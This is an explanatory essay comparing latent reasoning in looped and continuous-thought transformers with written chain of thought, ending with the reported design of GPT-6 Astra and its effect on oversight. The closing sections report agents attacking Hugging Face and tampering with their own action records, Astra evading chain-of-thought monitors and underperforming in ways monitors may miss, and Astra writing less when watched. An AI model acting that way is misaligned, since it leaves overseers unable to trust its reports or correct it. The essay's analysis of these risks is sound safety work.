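A model can track the cups through n instructions in about n written steps by writing down the new arrangement after each one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that about n steps are enough for every regular language, using a transformer with a fixed number of bits per number and hidden states whose length grows with log n.

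Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that models can solve more problems as their chains of thought get longer. For example, some problems can't be solved in any fixed multiple of n² written steps, where n is the length of the input, but can be solved in about n^2.2. The theorem assumes averaging attention, precision that grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and chain, and at least n written steps. It doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture about circuits.

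A transformer that reasons in text can in principle carry out any polynomial-time procedure if it generates enough tokens, so the case for latent reasoning has to rest on efficiency. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves this result, but also says that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice.

### What latent reasoning could save

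The best-studied example is graph reachability. Given a list of one-way flights between cities, can a traveller get from A to B?

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a transformer with only two layers can answer such questions using about D continuous thoughts. D is the largest number of flights needed between any two connected cities. After c thoughts, the hidden state is

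t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v

where V_c is the set of cities within c flights of A, and the sum adds up the vectors u_v of those cities. Suppose flights go from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E. The first thought is (u_A + u_B + u_C)/√3, and the second contains all five cities. At each step, attention finds every flight that leaves a city in the current thought and adds its destination. A model that reasons in text has to write either "B" or "C" next, and may have to come back for the other.

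When a fixed-depth transformer writes out its steps, the best known method takes on the order of n² steps for n cities. With 1,000 cities and a D of 10, that means roughly a million tokens, compared with ten continuous thoughts. Zhu and colleagues haven't proved that text can't do better, and they leave that to future work.

The proof also assumes a maximum input length, a separate token for each city, and a hidden state at least as long as the vocabulary. It relies heavily on the last assumption. If a vector has a separate direction for each of 1,000 cities, it works like a checklist on which the network can tick many cities at once. No practical vector could have a separate direction for every possible chess position. Small trained networks have learned to search in a similar way, but on graphs where such a checklist was feasible.

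Looped transformers can need even fewer rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that repeating a block of layers about log n times is enough for reachability. The usual parallel method doubles the route length it covers each round. If one round finds which cities are joined by up to two flights, the next finds those joined by up to four, and ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 flights. If the standard conjectures about circuits hold, the number of written steps would have to grow faster than log n. The proof assumes averaging attention and a slightly modified form of the normalisation that transformers apply between layers.

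Xu and Sato (2025) generalise this in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. The number of written steps needs to grow only with the size of a computation, meaning its total number of operations, while the number of latent iterations needs to grow only with its depth, meaning the number of rounds it takes when independent operations run at the same time. Combining 1,024 rearrangements of the cups takes 1,023 operations, but the network can finish in ten rounds by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on.

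Xu and Sato assume about log n bits per number and a computation of polynomial size, and they allow a different network for each input length. In their construction, the latent reasoner saves time by using more weights, and the number of weights grows with the size of the computation. They prove that latent reasoning is strictly stronger when the number of steps is a power of log n, assuming that deeper circuits of certain kinds are more powerful than shallower ones.

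They also found a task on which reasoning in text does better than latent reasoning. Testing random guesses is a good way to estimate how many solutions a logical formula has. A model that reasons in text can run this procedure because it picks its tokens at random, whereas their latent reasoner is deterministic until it writes its answer. The proof assumes that, for a broad class of counting problems, randomised methods can do more than deterministic ones. The advantage seems to come more from randomness than from words, because a developer could add random numbers to the hidden state. The result still qualifies the essay's claim that in the limit neuralese is strictly more powerful than written reasoning.

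### What text provides

The theorems concern what some set of weights could compute. Text has its main advantages in training, where developers have to find those weights.

The most obvious advantage of reasoning in text is the amount of training data. Books, websites and code repositories contain an enormous number of arguments, proofs and worked solutions, and learning to predict them trains a model to reason in the same form it will later use. No comparable collection of hidden states exists for training a model to reason without text. A useful model also has to produce essays, emails or programs. If its internal concepts are far from human language, it must translate them, and if they are close, it gains less from reasoning without language.

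Text also allows training in parallel. When a model learns from an existing document, every token is known in advance, so the network can process all positions at once. A document of 10,000 tokens then takes 470 sequential steps on a network like Qwen3-235B. With a continuous thought at every position, each position's input would depend on the previous position's result, and the same document would take 4.7 million. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) connects this to the TC⁰ limit, arguing that transformers are weak at serial computation because their design makes them easy to run in parallel. Any other architecture that trains as easily at a massive scale will probably have similar limits.

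Long chains of activations are also harder to train because the error has to pass back through every step. The gradient is roughly a product with one factor per step. Over 100 steps, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size if each factor is 0.9, and grows nearly 14,000-fold if each is 1.1. Developers can calculate the gradient through only the last few steps, but then the error no longer directly corrects the earlier steps. Training on written solutions avoids much of this problem because they provide a target for every token.

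Discrete symbols also resist drift. Suppose a network needs to remember the number 7 for 50 steps, and each step shifts the stored value slightly. The value might end up at 7.4, but a model that writes "7" at each step starts again from exactly 7. Writing can make things worse if the value has drifted to 7.6, because the model may write "8" and continue from there. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes a related problem in training, where latent steps can drift away from meaningful computation if each step has no target. Neither problem shows that reasoning has to use words. In the flight example, the second layer removes any city whose weight falls below a threshold and makes the remaining weights equal. This removes small errors from the hidden state, much as writing would, while keeping several possibilities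 open.

Finally, a model can reread and correct written steps, and software can check them. A reader's comment on *13 Arguments* suggests that a model could mark a mistake in its own reasoning, continue from the corrected version, and train on the result if the answer improved. The essay's author replies that latent reasoners might learn to examine their own activations, but concedes that this could be much harder. Developers and customers also use readable steps to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and companies use them to detect misuse.

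### Would a switch be worth the cost?

*13 Arguments* lists six arguments for a transition to neuralese and seven against, without reaching a confident view. When the essay appeared, no neuralese model had worked at scale. The most important argument for the transition is probably the growing share of reinforcement learning in training. According to the essay, companies until recently used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later stages, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two were about equal.

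Parallel training helps mainly when the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own attempts one token at a time, and the reward usually arrives only at the end, so a latent reasoner is at much less of a disadvantage there. Suppose a recurrent design doubled the compute needed for pretraining. Total compute would rise by 99% if pretraining used 100 times as much as everything else, but only by 50% if the two were equal. Even 50% is a lot, so it may be more practical to pretrain an ordinary transformer on text and convert it afterwards. The converted model would still have to learn to use hidden states it has never had to take as input before.

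The essay also argues that gradient descent should find better ways to combine reasoning steps inside the weights than through a series of tokens, because the weights allow many more combinations. As with joint training, better solutions may exist but be hard to find, and here shrinking and exploding gradients add to the difficulty.

Latency is a separate problem. Companies rarely train a model for more than about six months, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. If each update of the weights takes ten seconds, six months allows about 1.6 million updates. If a network four times as deep takes 40 seconds per update, the same period allows about 400,000. Developers can process more examples in each update, but beyond a certain batch size the extra examples help very little. The deeper network would have to learn more from each example to compensate, which is possible but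 far from certain.

These drawbacks affect the two kinds of latent reasoning differently. Continuous thoughts can't be trained in parallel across positions. A looped transformer trained on ordinary text can, because the repetition happens within each position and every token is known in advance. Its main drawback is the additional computation and time for each pass. This makes looping the easier change for a company that already trains transformers, but a looped model that writes a token after every few rounds only does more computation between words.

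## Do models that reason without text do better than models that reason in text?

Experimental results from trained models are more mixed than the theorems, and the answer differs for speed, for accuracy at equal compute and for scale. Researchers have mainly tried two methods, continuous thoughts and looping.

### Feeding hidden states back

Coconut, published in 2024, brought continuous thoughts to language models. After reading the question, the model produces a set number of thoughts. Each thought is a final hidden state, which has the same length as a token's vector, so the software can feed it to the bottom layer as the next input. The model then writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

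Coconut's training started from written solutions and replaced their steps, in stages, with thoughts. The training loss didn't specify what a thought should contain. The hope was that a thought could hold several possible next steps at once.

Methods of this kind did well on small models but fell behind on larger ones. Fan and colleagues compared several of them on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The best earlier method in their main comparison combines CODI and SIM-CoT. CODI trains one of the model's hidden states to resemble that of a model that reasons in writing. SIM-CoT trains a second network to recover each written step from the corresponding thought. The comparison also includes LOTUS, Fan and colleagues' own method.

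| Base model | Answers directly | CODI + SIM-CoT | LOTUS | LOTUS + CODI | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 19.1% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 28.8% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 58.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 38.3% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 70.6% | 71.5% |

CODI and SIM-CoT matched written reasoning with the smallest model but were more than nine points behind with the largest. LOTUS stayed within 1.5 points of written reasoning at every size, and adding CODI's technique reduced the gap at 3 billion parameters to 0.9 points.

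### How LOTUS closed the gap

LOTUS combines continuous thoughts with looping. The software inserts 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25. Each block corresponds to one step of a written solution. The model processes all 150 positions together and repeats this six times, each time adding its previous result to the blanks' starting vectors. It then writes the answer from the final vectors, without turning them into words.

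During training, however, the model's normal output layer does convert each final vector into token probabilities, and one loss compares these with the matching token in the written solution. This gives every latent position a target, which Coconut's thoughts lacked. A second loss scores the answer.

LOTUS therefore depends heavily on written reasoning. Fan and colleagues trained it on 385,000 problems with worked steps, and when they left out the loss on those steps, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. The result shows that a network can learn to carry out familiar written steps in its activations, but not that it can discover kinds of reasoning that would be hard to put into words, which is the more ambitious hope for latent reasoning.

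LOTUS did slightly better than written reasoning on three other sets of maths problems, averaging 63.9% against 62.1%. Most of this lead came from SVAMP, where it scored 75.7% against 71.0%. On GSM-Hard, the hardest of the three, it scored a percentage point lower than written reasoning.

The gain in speed is clearer. When the written steps were short formulas, the model that reasoned without text spent 133 milliseconds thinking per problem, compared with 339 for a model that wrote the steps out. When the steps were full sentences, it spent 141 milliseconds instead of 964, at almost the same accuracy (68.1% against 68.4%). Thinking was thus 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. With short formulas, the whole response was 2.1 times faster, because reading the question and writing the answer take about as long in both models.

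LOTUS takes less time than reasoning in text but uses more computation. It runs 150 positions through the network six times, which makes 900 position updates. Written steps that fit in the same blocks would need at most 150. LOTUS is faster because a modern chip can process many positions in parallel in little more time than one takes. Going from 6 latent positions to 300 added only 30 milliseconds. But Fan and colleagues timed one problem at a time on a single chip. A company that serves thousands of users already fills its chips with parallel work, so it might gain much less.

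The number of steps is also fixed in advance. Six blocks are enough for 99% of GSM8K solutions, and the model writes out the rest of any longer solution as text. A difficult proof or a day of programming can take thousands of steps. Fan and colleagues tested only maths.

### Looping a block of layers

A looped transformer adds computation at each position without needing extra positions. In Huginn (2025), a token's vector goes once through two opening layers, repeatedly through the same four middle layers, and once through two closing layers that prepare the output. Before each repetition, the network mixes the opening layers' result back in. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and uses 32 loops. Ouro (2025) has versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and runs its whole stack of layers four times. Both output an ordinary token after the last loop, so they can also produce a chain of thought.

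Huginn and Ouro matched or beat much larger ordinary models on reasoning benchmarks, which made looping look very efficient. But each loop takes about as much computation as a separate set of layers would. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that the larger Ouro should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of 112 billion.

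The figure for Huginn seems too high, because only half of its layers repeat. Huginn runs 2 + (32 × 4) + 2 = 132 layers per token, 16.5 times the eight it would run in a single pass. A fairer comparison would therefore be with an unlooped model of roughly 58 billion parameters. Still, a looped model that beats an unlooped model of the same size may do so only because it uses more computation.

Huginn's developers varied the number of loops during training, partly so that users could choose more loops for harder problems. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) reports that this hasn't worked well for general language models. Gains level off near the average number of loops used in training, and Ouro's developers also found no benefit from going beyond the trained number. Similarly, a seventh pass lowered LOTUS's accuracy from 70.0% to 69.3%. Written reasoning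 is more flexible because a model can keep writing when a problem is hard.

### What one loop is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much looping helps when compute is equal. They trained 116 models at six training budgets, with one, two, four or eight loops, where one loop is an ordinary transformer. Every model ran 20 layers per token, so models of the same width needed almost the same computation per token. The looped models reached 20 layers by repeating a smaller block, so they had 31% to 61% of the parameters of an ordinary model of the same width.

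The researchers then fitted one formula for the loss to all 116 models:

L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^−α + B·D^−β

N_once is the number of parameters in layers that run once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, r is the number of loops and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The expression in brackets is the model's effective size, the size of an ordinary model that would reach the same loss after training on the same number of tokens.

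The exponent φ measures how much looping a block helps. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if φ were 0, the extra runs would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

Suppose an ordinary model has 20 layers with 50 million parameters each, or 1 billion in total. The matching looped model has two opening layers, a block of four layers that runs four times, and two closing layers. It also runs 2 + (4 × 4) + 2 = 20 layers per token, so training it on the same text takes about as much compute. But it stores only eight layers, or about 410 million parameters including the small layer that mixes the input back in.

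Its effective size is larger than that, at roughly 580 million parameters. The opening and closing layers contribute 200 million, and the repeated block's 200 million count 4^0.46 ≈ 1.89 times, which adds about 378 million. Training this looped model therefore takes as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model, but gives the performance of one with 580 million.

The best models with four loops had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the best ordinary models. The gap didn't close with more training. In a pair of runs with about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment, the four-loop model's loss was 0.061 higher, which makes its perplexity about 6% higher.

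Loops aren't always worth the same amount, though, and two changes to the method moved φ in opposite directions:

- **Truncated backpropagation** calculates the gradient through only the last half of the loops. This saves about 30% of the training compute per token, which developers can spend on more text. The loss fell, but φ dropped to 0.38, probably because the early loops no longer received a direct training signal.
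- **Hyperconnections** carry two parallel streams of activations from loop to loop and learn how to mix them. They raised φ to 0.65. With two loops, the looped model matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets.

With these values, the 410-million-parameter model would have an effective size of about 540 million under truncated backpropagation and 690 million with hyperconnections, still well short of 1 billion. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of hyperconnections, because the ordinary models didn't have them and might have improved with them too.

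Later work on dense models like these mostly agrees. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) fits a different scaling law, under which an unlooped model always has a larger effective size than a fully trained looped model of equal compute. According to the paper, experiments haven't confirmed this for very deep loops. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model with an unlooped one that has 2.7 times as many parameters and needs the same compute to run. The looped model came within about a point of the unlooped one on maths and reading comprehension but did worse on knowledge and common sense. It also took more compute to train.

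Looping is therefore a good way for a dense model to save memory, which could matter on a phone or a robot, but it's a poor way to save training compute.

### Getting the lost parameters back

A looped dense model does worse than an unlooped one at equal compute, largely because it has fewer different weights. Mixture-of-experts models can make up for this, because developers can add more experts with little extra computation per token.

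*SMELT* (2026), a study by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, applies this idea. Its looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the researchers made the layers narrower, then added experts until the total number of parameters matched the ordinary model's. In one pair of models, they reduced the width from 1,280 to 1,056 and raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. They matched computation, total parameters and memory for stored activations to within about 4%.

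The looped models had lower loss at every size, up to 54 billion parameters. At a training budget of 10²⁰ operations, they reached the same loss with 6.8% to 10.0% less compute, depending on how sparse the model was. At 10²¹ operations, they needed 14.7% to 18.0% less. These estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals running from 8% to 28% at the larger budget, but this is the strongest evidence that looping can use computation better than ordinary layers do.

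Using more than two loops didn't help in these experiments. In a test on smaller models, the loss was 1.945 without looping, 1.926 with two loops, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four. The researchers had to make the layers narrower with each additional loop to stay within the budget. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes a different recipe for mixture-of-experts models, in which perplexity kept improving up to four loops. Its experiments only go up to about 1.7 billion parameters and 60 billion training tokens, so it's too early to say whether two is a general limit.

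*Loop the Loopies!* presents Loopie, a larger model trained much further. It has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion of them for each token. Unusually, it runs each layer twice before starting the next, so three layers would run in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, whereas Ouro would run them in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. In a direct comparison on a smaller model, running each layer twice in a row did worse at first but pulled ahead after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

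Gao and colleagues compared Loopie with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens. Loopie started behind, overtook it after roughly 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead. The abstract describes the two models as having the same compute budget, but the researchers matched the time each training step took. They estimate that Loopie's layers do about 1.42 times as much computation.

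Loopie can do this because it stores 27 layers instead of the ordinary model's 48. The memory this frees lets each chip process twice as many sequences at once and keeps the chip busier. This saves money for a company that pays for chips by the hour. But the saving depends on the hardware and software, and it doesn't show that a looped model learns more from each operation.

| Test | Kind of model | What the researchers matched | Loops | Looped model's result |
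|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Dense, up to 1.1 billion parameters | Training compute | 2, 4, 8 | Behind |
| *Closing the Loop* | Dense, against a 3.9-billion-parameter model | Training text and compute to run the model | Several | Level or behind |
| *SMELT* | Mixture of experts, up to 54 billion | Compute per token, parameters and activation memory | 2 | Ahead |
| Gao and colleagues | Mixture of experts, 20 billion | Training time | 2 | Ahead after 600 billion tokens |

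Loopie also combines looping with written reasoning. After pretraining, its developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens of instructions, maths, code and reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to improve its written "thinking traces". Gao and colleagues claim that the finished model reasons at a frontier level. If they're right, that performance comes from looping and written reasoning together.

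### Are looped models better at reasoning than their loss suggests?

Average loss may understate the benefits of loops. A model stores facts in its weights, so a model with fewer weights should store fewer facts. Working through a problem may depend more on how many steps the model can take in a row than on how many weights it has.

An influential 2025 study by Saunshi and colleagues, using models with between 170 million and 1 billion parameters, supports this idea. At equal compute, their looped models had worse perplexity than ordinary ones but did better on reasoning tasks than their perplexity would suggest. *Closing the Loop* reports a similar pattern, in which the looped model almost matched the ordinary one on maths but was clearly weaker on knowledge.

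Schwethelm and colleagues looked for the same effect and couldn't confirm it. When they fitted their formula to separate kinds of question, φ was 0.58 for factual knowledge and 0.71 for reading comprehension, compared with 0.46 for overall loss. So looping did less harm when the answer was in the text the model had just read. On maths word problems and simple reasoning puzzles, results with one, two, four and eight loops differed no more than results from repeated training runs. Their models may have been too small, or too lightly trained on reasoning, to show an effect.

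*SMELT* adds some larger-scale evidence. It used ordinary models to estimate what benchmark score normally goes with each level of loss. The looped models scored higher than this predicted, so they weren't only benefiting from lower loss. Among kinds of training text, the gain was largest on computer code, and it also grew when the prompt contained more worked examples. Both results fit the idea that loops help a model use the information it is given, which is useful for reasoning but isn't the same thing.

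Looped models probably have some advantage on tasks that depend on using context. The evidence for a special advantage in multi-step reasoning is weaker and comes mostly from small models.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning ought to suit latent reasoning better than pretraining does, but the results so far have been disappointing. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes two failures. Ouro's developers got no significant gain from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They blamed this partly on the model having little left to gain and partly on software that couldn't easily handle a variable number of loops.

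Another group applied a standard method called GRPO to a model with Coconut-style continuous thoughts, and accuracy didn't improve. GRPO generates several attempts at a problem, compares their rewards, and makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. A continuous thought contains no tokens, so it has no probability for GRPO to raise.

Kshirsagar had more success with chess, training Qwen3-14B, a general language model, on 12,002 positions with written explanations. Kshirsagar then replaced the sections of the explanations, one at a time, with thoughts that weren't in words, and finally used reinforcement learning. A move earned a reward for quality only if it was legal. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61% during reinforcement learning, compared with 52% for a version that reasoned in words and had the same kind of training. The quality of the moves, as judged by the chess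 program Stockfish, didn't improve.

### Do the latent steps do the reasoning?

A model can improve after training with latent thoughts even if it doesn't use them to reason. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the thoughts and see whether the output changes. Kshirsagar did this with the chess model before and after reinforcement learning, and compared the results with the model's normal play.

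| Change to the thoughts | Effect on legal moves |
|---|---|
| Replace them all with one fixed vector | None detectable |
| Replace them with random noise of similar size | None detectable |
| Remove them | Small loss |
| Remove them and pad the input to its original length | Small loss |
| Set them to exactly zero | Fall to 1% before reinforcement learning, 9% after |

Removing the thoughts caused small losses, but for the final model these became statistically clear only when Kshirsagar repeated the tests with ten times as many positions.

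The model played legal moves as often with a fixed vector, which contains no information about the board, as with its own thoughts. So the thoughts can't have contained much that the model needed for legal play. Kshirsagar concludes that the training improved the weights and that the model doesn't use its thoughts as a scratchpad. The collapse with zeros doesn't contradict this, because a vector of zeros is very unlike anything the network processed in training and could disrupt later layers whatever the thoughts normally contain.

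However, this is one model studied by one independent researcher. Legality is also a limited test, because the model still has the whole position in its input when it chooses a move, and checking whether a move is legal takes few steps compared with planning ahead. If the thoughts had improved the quality of its moves, replacing them might have hurt its performance more.

The evidence from LOTUS suggests the opposite, though less directly. When Fan and colleagues ran the trained model for one pass instead of six, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 22.7%, below the 38.3% of a model trained to answer immediately. The trained model's answers clearly depend on the repeated passes. But the vectors after one pass also differ from those the model learned to answer from, so some of the drop may come from that mismatch.

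Fan and colleagues could also read much of the reasoning in the final vectors. The most likely token at a position matched the written solution 71% of the time. Numbers that appeared only in a different, equally valid solution were among the top five tokens 64% of the time. This suggests that the vectors hold parts of more than one solution, as Coconut's developers had hoped. But a model can represent a number without using it, so a better test would replace one intermediate number with another and check whether the answer changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar when they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude.

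Loops may also improve a model without adding anything like a reasoning step. In the *SMELT* models, the second run through a layer mostly chose the same experts and attended to the same tokens as the first. Its changes to the hidden state were larger but pointed in a similar direction. *SMELT* interprets this as the second run strengthening the first. The second run also directed less attention to the opening tokens of a text, which often attract attention regardless of their meaning, and more to relevant ones.

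### Speed, accuracy and scale

The strongest argument for latent reasoning is speed. LOTUS shows that a model can do short, familiar calculations several times faster in its activations than by writing them out, with almost the same accuracy. This speed will probably matter most when one user needs a quick response, as with a robot or a voice assistant, and least when a company wants to serve as many people as possible from the same chips.

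Whether looping improves accuracy at equal compute depends on the kind of model. Dense looped models do worse on overall loss, while mixture-of-experts models that loop twice seem to do somewhat better. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes the same split in the 2026 literature, and notes that the evidence for gains that grow with scale comes from proprietary data and a proprietary architecture. Other groups will have to reproduce those gains before developers can rely on them. A saving of 7% to 18% is useful, but ordinary improvements in data or training methods can be as large.

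Scale is the largest gap in the evidence. The biggest *SMELT* runs used about 2 × 10²¹ operations. Extending the fitted curves to 10²² operations gives a saving of around 20%, but two of the three 95% intervals start at zero. The researchers say that predictions for 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times beyond their experiments, would need training runs at that scale. The strongest result for reasoning that actually replaces text still comes from a 3-billion-parameter model doing school maths. These experiments can't show whether a frontier model would reason better without writing its steps down, whatever the reports about the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turn out to mean.

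## Does GPT-6 Astra reason outside text, and can people still follow its reasoning?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

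### What OpenAI has said about the design

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph shows which operations have to wait for the results of others, so its depth measures how many must run one after another, known as the model's serial depth. This implies a limit on how much Astra can compute before each token, but Pachocki didn't mention looping. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also fit this description, but he still thinks it's highly likely that Astra uses some looping.

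*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. This comes close to confirming that Astra uses looping, although it is Kahn's paraphrase. Pachocki also promised to share more about the architecture later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data and reinforcement learning in its account of Astra's training, but not the number of layers or loops. On 5 December, draganover (2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Looping is the most likely reading of the evidence, but outsiders don't know how many loops Astra runs or which layers it repeats.

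### Why looping leaves the chain of thought in place

Looped transformers such as Huginn and Ouro still write a token each time they finish looping, so they can produce a chain of thought as long as any other model's. Kahn wrongly claims that the only natural language a looped transformer produces is its final answer.

A looped model may need fewer written steps because it does more computation between them. Raschka notes that a larger ordinary model may also need fewer. His example is OpenAI's previous generation, in which the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna used about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance. A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so it writes less text to correct them.

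Raschka also describes an August 2026 experiment with a bigger change than looping. In the "full-bandwidth transformer", each forward pass receives the previous position's final hidden state along with the token just written. A base model with this design and 1 billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to maths problems, with the same or better accuracy, but its solutions were no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions. They didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would also have shortened the solutions.

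### Could OpenAI simply turn up the loops?

Greenblatt's main worry is that the number of loops could be set low for now and easily raised once competitors catch up. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay by the same writer as *13 Arguments*, explains why this would be a new kind of risk. Developers can't deepen an ordinary transformer after training it, and training a deeper one from the start is slower and more expensive. With a looped transformer, they could do nearly all the training with a few loops and then run the model with many. Based on Pachocki's statement, the writer guesses that Astra uses three or four loops.

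Running more loops would help only if the network could make use of loop counts that were rare or absent in training. In smaller models, gains usually level off near the number of loops used in training. Huginn is a partial exception. Its score on a common-sense test stopped improving after about eight loops, but its maths and programming scores kept rising for longer.

OpenAI could also train the next model with more loops, but that has its own drawbacks. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model trained on 28 trillion tokens, runs its 22 layers twice. According to Raschka, its developers found that further passes brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. Each pass also needs its own stored keys and values. When the developers let the two passes share them, memory use halved but performance fell.

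Extra loops also have to help more than the extra text the model could write instead. If a user's budget covers 12,000 passes through the network, a model with three loops can write 4,000 tokens, while one with 30 loops can write only 400. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, OpenAI must have decided that a low number of loops gives the best balance. This is a guess, but it fits the mixture-of-experts experiments, where two loops did best in *SMELT* and Loopie's developers also chose two. Nobody has published a comparison of loop counts at the scale of a frontier model, or one in which long reinforcement learning taught the network to use many loops.

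### How much hidden depth is too much?

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed a criterion for whether an AI system primarily relies on text. While the system generates an answer, every chain of more than 100,000 serial operations must pass through words, or pieces of words, that make sense to at least some human readers. The words don't have to describe the reasoning faithfully. Roger estimates that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so a similar model could loop through its layers 250 times before writing a token and still meet the criterion.

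GPT-4's number of layers isn't public. If it had 120, the figure that Astral Codex Ten uses for illustration, and each layer took five operations, one pass would take 600. At twice that depth, Astra would perform 1,200 operations before each token, and it would have to be more than 80 times deeper to break Roger's limit. It would also be well below the 10,000 operations that *13 Arguments* uses as its threshold for neuralese, so by both standards Astra would still reason in text.

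Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks such standards are much too generous. He asked experts on circuit complexity, the field behind the TC⁰ results, how much protection a limit on depth provides. They told him the limit has to be very low to rule out much, and he calls a limit in the hundreds (he seems to mean layers) "a fake bound". The theory partly explains why, since 80 layers are enough to track five cups through hundreds of thousands of instructions.

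A model can also get around its overseers without doing all its thinking silently. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and some of them tampered with the records of their own actions. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* concludes from this that subverting oversight takes less hidden reasoning than its author had thought. The author still doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for a robust strategy of this kind, but thinks 10 or 20 times might be.

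Roger's threshold therefore works better as a definition of relying on text than as a safety limit. Safety depends more on what the model can do without writing than on how many operations it performs.

### Why written reasoning helps with oversight

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models that think in human language give developers an unusual opportunity, because a person or another model can check the reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may be fragile, so they recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

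Reading a model's reasoning is most useful when its actions alone are ambiguous. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous skills may lack the skills or may be hiding them, and the wrong answers look the same either way. Written reasoning can also help people investigate an incident afterwards. Much of what investigators know about the Hugging Face attack comes from the agents' chains of thought.

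### How readable is Astra's reasoning?

According to OpenAI, Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". To measure this, OpenAI had the model perform tasks and then asked a second model, the monitor, questions about its behaviour. In some tests, the researchers added a hint to a problem, and the monitor had to work out whether the hint had changed the answer. The score combines how often the monitor detects the behaviour in question with how often it correctly reports its absence.

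A monitor given only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote shorter, less informative chains and more often wrote almost nothing. Much of the gap disappeared when the two models' chains were equally long. It remained in a few tests, including one on health questions where added information shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently. A monitor given only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but one given everything generally did worse with Astra.

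The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a competition maths problem Astra can solve without writing out any reasoning. It reported the difficulty at which Astra succeeds half the time, expressed as the time a person would need to solve the problem. It also tested controllability, the ability to follow instructions about the form of the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. High controllability is bad for oversight because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it.

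| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of maths problems solved without writing (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about reasoning obeyed (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Instructions about reasoning obeyed, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the first result. The rise in controllability is better supported, because two organisations found it separately. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented low controllability as a reason for confidence in monitoring.

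These results describe what Astra can do, since the researchers told it to avoid detection in most of OpenAI's evasion tests. With those instructions, a monitor that read only the chain of thought missed far more with Astra than with Sol. Monitors that also saw the model's actions caught most sabotage, but OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming. In one test, Astra also wrote much less simply because it knew a monitor was reading its reasoning.

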